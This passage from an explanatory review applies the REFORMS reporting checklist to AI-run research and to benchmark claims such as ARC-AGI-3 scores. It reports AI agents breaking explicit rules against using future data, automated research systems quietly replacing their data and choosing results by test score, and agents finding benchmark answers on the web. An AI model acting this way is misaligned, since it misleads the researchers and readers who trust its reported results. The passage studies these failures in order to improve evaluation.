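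| Instruction | DeepSeek V3 (August) | GPT-4o (August) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September) | GPT-6-astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUC; time of prediction not stated | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a warning of an audit | 5 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Maximise AUC, with feedback from an automatic check | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

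Telling the newer models when the prediction would be made reduced leakage from every run to none, though zero leaks in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. In a separate test, a Claude Fable 5.1 chat session did not leak under either of the first two instructions. Bao and colleagues no longer have the full logs of the August runs, so the evidence that agents break an explicit rule is weaker than the evidence that they leak without one.

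An agent that hasn't been told the time of prediction breaks no instruction by using data from after it. To answer item 6c, on whether each input is legitimate, a researcher has to establish that time. Bao and colleagues did not test REFORMS, but their result suggests that answering the item before an agent starts work would help more than answering it afterwards.

This kind of leakage can also be hard to detect from a model's score. On 430,731 real hospital admissions, the leaking inputs raised the AUC by only 0.07, but they added 0.38 to another measure that depends more on how well a model picks out the rare deaths. Bao and colleagues based their rules on published guidance, but independent clinical experts have not yet validated the rules.

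In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate the whole research process, from the idea to the finished paper. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it before. To detect training on test data, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that was not trained on the test data should then score no more than about 80% or 70%.

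Luo and colleagues concluded that neither system trained on the test data. But both sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller sample or with data they had generated, and did not always disclose this in the paper. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy between 97% and 100%.

Both systems also chose what to report partly by test score, the error that item 5d is meant to reveal. Luo and colleagues had each system pick the best of five finished experiments, then repeated this with the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It had never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results before the reversal, but did so 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory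 shifted in the same direction, but less. Both systems ran on models that are now well out of date, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But the flaw was partly in the systems' design, because the component that selected experiments had access to the test scores.

### Can AI check the papers?

If AI can also find such errors, checking may become easy enough to do routinely. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six language models a paper that reported 99% accuracy at recognising gestures. The data came from only six people, and the researchers appear to have split it at random, which would put the same people in both the training and test sets. All six models identified the problem. But the prompt asked them whether the results were free from leakage, and Varga included no sound papers, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would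 raise false alarms.

Luo and colleagues did include sound examples. For each of four kinds of error, they gave a language model 200 automated research projects, half of which contained the error. Working from the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the code and activity logs it was right 74% of the time, and for leakage its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. It still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The gesture paper contained the warning signs in its text, whereas Luo and colleagues had planted their leakage in the code and logs. These results support REFORMS's emphasis on releasing code. For AI-generated research, Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs too.

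One conference has made automated reproducibility checks part of publication. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how an agent examined 133 tables and figures in 36 accepted papers. Authors first completed a checklist stating, for each result, which command produces it, how closely the output should match and what might prevent reproduction. The agent then inspected the code and ran it where feasible, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise.

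The agent's check failed for 85 of the 133 results, but 68 of these failures gave no reason to ask the authors for anything, for example because an experiment took too long to run or used private data. The reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and results that did not match the paper. They closed all 20 after the authors fixed or explained them, although some results remained only partly reproduced. The conference would not publish a paper with an open issue, so these authors had a stronger reason to respond than a voluntary checklist provides.

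The authors' answers also influenced what the agent inspected and whether it asked for changes. This saves effort when the answers are honest, but authors could exploit it. Dong and colleagues cite a test of an AI assistant that compares NeurIPS checklist answers with the manuscript. The assistant's assessments became more favourable when researchers rewrote the checklist explanations without changing the manuscripts. The conference audit was also designed to test reproducibility, so an analysis that over-sampled before splitting the data could have passed.

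## Can the checklist be used to judge claims about what AI systems can do?

Claims about what AI systems can do usually rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare systems. Kapoor and colleagues did not write REFORMS with these claims in mind. They exclude research on machine-learning methods, where a benchmark score is often the whole result.

People mostly use benchmark scores to judge what a model can do outside the benchmark. When a company cites a score on programming tasks as evidence that its model can do a programmer's work, the tasks are a sample and the work is the target population. REFORMS was written for claims with this structure. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this use, suggesting that parts of the checklist could help methods research when a benchmark influences how scientists apply a method, even though its tasks don't represent real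 problems.

The main objection is that companies selling the most capable models rarely publish their training data or code, so outsiders can't answer the items on data sources (3a), code (2b) or the separation of training and test data (6a). Kapoor and colleagues add that a proprietary model may respond differently to the same input and may change without adequate notice, so even a complete script might not reproduce a result. They call large general-purpose models a grey area and let authors and referees decide whether the checklist is useful. A business choosing a model for its own work may not need the checklist, since it can test the candidates on that work. For commercial prediction, Kapoor and colleagues consider that kind of feedback a better test than a checklist.

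These are good reasons not to demand the whole form, but some of its questions concern the test more than the model. If an independent organiser writes new tasks and keeps them secret, readers can be fairly confident that the model did not train on them, even if they never see the training data. Six items carry over with little change:

| Item | Question about a capability claim |
|---|---|
| 1a target population | What work, under what conditions, is the claim about? |
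| 3g representativeness | Why should the benchmark's tasks resemble that work? |
| 5f baselines | Did the rival systems or people have the same tools, memory and number of attempts? |
| 6b dependencies and duplicates | Could the system have met the tasks or their answers before or during the test? |
| 7b uncertainty | How much would the score change with another run, or with other tasks of the same kind? |
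| 8b limits | On what similar work should nobody expect this performance? |

### Could the system have met the answers?

In an ordinary study, item 6b is about related or duplicate records in the training and test sets. An AI agent that can browse the web and keep notes has more ways to come across the test answers. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these ways for agents that build machine-learning models on their own.

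Contamination occurs when benchmark tasks or their answers are in the data used to train the underlying language model. For example, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, reports that OpenAI said it had trained o3-preview, an early version of o3, on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. This doesn't prove that the model's score was inflated, since a benchmark may set some tasks aside for training, but readers need to know it to judge how new the test was to the model.

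An agent may also find the answers during the test. MLE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, and winners of such competitions often publish their solutions. Some agents search the web for winning solutions to similar tasks, and Jin and colleagues found no report that the developers had prevented these agents from finding solutions to the test task itself.

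The third possibility is that an agent reuses notes from tasks it has already done. Learning this way is legitimate, as it is for people, but the notes leak answers if they come from the test task or from a later task that built on it. Excluding the test task by name therefore isn't enough. For example, one gold-medal entry in the second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest on Kaggle reused code from the winner of the first, so notes on the second contest could reveal a solution to the first.

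The best agent earned a medal in 17% of MLE-bench competitions in late 2024 and in over 60% in early 2026. The leaderboard has since paused new submissions, partly because of concerns about these practices. Jin and colleagues do not estimate how much of the rise came from leakage.

They built a benchmark that controls where the notes come from. They held out 12 of 160 Kaggle competitions as test tasks and took notes only from the other 148, none of which could have been influenced by the 12. The notes raised an agent's average normalised score by 123.9%. A large gain from notes is therefore not in itself a sign of leakage, so a reader has to know where the notes came from. The design does not rule out contamination of the underlying language model. That requires a separate precaution, such as using only tasks released after the model's training ended.

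### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. At each step, the agent receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A score of 100% means that a system completed every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

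*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups using the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapted setup.

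The 70.3% is evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with other models when all of them have the same interface, while the 100% is evidence of what it can do with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it, which any developer can use. A customer who wants to know what the product can do should care more about the 100%, but judging whose model is better requires the 70.3% or adapted scores for all the rivals. The choice of setup affects the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but according to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

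News coverage of the September launch of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* included a comparison that would have failed item 5f. Outlets set the model's announced score of 99.9% beside the 7.8% of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had published the comparison itself, later pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the standard setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that setup, which is still a very large improvement. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, told The Decoder that he accepts different settings for different providers if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

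GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how much a single model's score can vary. ARC Prize publishes some of the games and withholds others, which it calls semi-private.

| Games | Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| Public | Hidden reasoning kept, long histories condensed | 38.3% |
| Public | Schema, a custom setup | 95.35% |

The last figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their setup has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They also reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Keeping the better score can only raise the result, so part of the increase may come from selection, the problem that item 5d is meant to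 reveal. The games were also public, which makes item 6b harder to answer. But selection can hardly account for most of a rise from 13% to 95%.

A milder form of selection probably affected the launch figures for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) found that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which the company later changed to 99.99%. In ARC Prize's results for the adapted setup, 98.6% is the score at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% is the best score across the six effort levels, so OpenAI seems to have replaced the first with the second. The company said such changes between drafts and final versions are normal. The difference is too small to matter here, but the choice of which benchmarks to show may matter more. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's launch graphs for the later model as somewhat selected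 to make it look good.

Item 7b, on uncertainty estimates, is the least well answered. ARC Prize gives one score for each setting, without an interval. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with low reasoning effort, and without repeated runs a reader can't tell whether the drop is due to chance. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, but that describes variation between runs and setups, and the choice of tasks adds more. If the 25 public games are a random sample of such games, the standard error of a 38.3% average could be as high as √(0.383 × 0.617/25), or about 10 points. Even a system that succeeds on all of 50 independent tasks could have a true failure rate of up to 7%.

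Readers need to know the number of tasks to make such calculations. According to TNW, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked for details of OpenAI's internal test of how often GPT-6 Astra invents facts and found that the company had not even published the number of test items.

ARC Prize answers item 8b well. It states that the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world, and that it does not regard GPT-6 Astra's score as proof of human-level general intelligence. The comparison with humans also needs care, because ARC Prize's report that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

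### When tests understate ability

The errors described so far mostly make AI systems look better than they are, but a poor test can also make them look worse. The 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's researchers noticed that the standard setup discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings nearly tripled the score and cut the model's output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra found a large effect of the same kind. Treating the 7.8% as a measure of how well the model could learn a simple game would have badly underestimated its ability.

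In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that academic studies often have a similar problem. They searched a database of scholarly work for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 and identified 18,574 that evaluated language models, in fields including medicine, law and education. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available when that paper's researchers ran their tests. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150.

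In the median paper, the models were 10.45 points behind the best available, and this gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the gap was due to delay, but researchers also tested cheaper models when a stronger one from the same family was available, for example using GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.

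The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Of the papers with full text available, 18.4% stated when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful than most, but the difference suggests that the headline figure depends heavily on the estimated dates.

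A study of an old model such as GPT-4o mini can be sound, but it doesn't support the conclusion that "AI" cannot diagnose patients. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general. In REFORMS terms, the target population is then all current AI systems and the sample is one or two old ones, so the authors would have difficulty with item 3g. Readers often can't correct for this themselves. Only 21.2% of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode disclosed in the full text whether it was on.

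Small handicaps in a test setup can together hide much of a model's ability. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine handicaps that each let a model show 90% of its ability. If the effects are independent, the model shows 0.9⁹, or 39%, of what it can do. They acknowledge that real features of a setup interact and that one may compensate for another. They did not rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a current model and a better setup.

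To fix the reporting, they propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist on the model's version and how researchers tested it. It is meant to supplement guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI, which cover clinical prediction models but not the common case of testing an existing chatbot on a professional task. They want editors and reviewers to enforce the checklist, and funders to require this disclosure and pay for access to better models. A VERSIO-AI form would address the conditions in 1a, whereas REFORMS has no item on whether the model is current.

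### When checking the result is better

Sometimes people can check a result directly, so they don't need to know how a system produced it. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a new drug whose properties a laboratory can easily verify, though the checklist could still improve the earlier experiments. They also expect REFORMS to help less with searches through vast spaces, such as the search for new materials, than with prediction.

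Mathematical proof is the clearest example. Lean, a program introduced in 2013, checks proofs that mathematicians or AI systems have written as code. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this reduces the need for mathematicians to check each other's work by hand or take it on trust. Once Lean has accepted a proof, the theorem is no less true because of contamination, a favourable setup or many failed attempts. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

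A correct proof settles the mathematical question but not every claim about the AI system. Faisal notes that the ARC Prize team links a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, to the same planning and exploration that ARC-AGI-3 tests. Such a proof shows that a mathematician and a model together can solve a problem of that difficulty. To judge how reliably the model does so, a reader would need to know how many problems it attempted and how much the mathematician contributed. For less famous results, item 6b applies again, this time to whether the proof is original. Many of the enzyme predictions that de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked were correct but already in a public database, and a valid proof may likewise repeat one from an obscure paper.

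### Reporting schemes for AI evaluations

Most claims about AI ability can't be checked by software the way Lean checks proofs, so readers depend on what evaluators report. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) doubt that another form would help much because, they argue, forms and checklists duplicate work and most evaluators haven't adopted them. They instead built a system that gathers details already published elsewhere and combines them into one record for each result.

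To decide what a record should contain, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations, and interviewed people who run or use evaluations. The system traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the MATH benchmark refers to accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500. The system then flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and records who reported the score and whether other reports differ.

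Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score was missing. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. As with ARC-AGI-3, these differences may come from different setups rather than mistakes.

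The system takes its information from existing databases, so a blank field means that those databases lack the detail, though the developer may have published it elsewhere. But Gringras and Salahshoor cite other evidence that disclosure is getting worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40 between its last two editions.

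Automatic collection avoids the work of filling out a form, but it also gives up the written justifications that make REFORMS demanding. A program can detect that nobody reported the prompt, but it can't supply a missing argument that the tasks represent a programmer's or a doctor's work. Benchmark designers have to start making that argument. Gringras and Salahshoor point to a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, who examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and made eight recommendations for ensuring that a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to.
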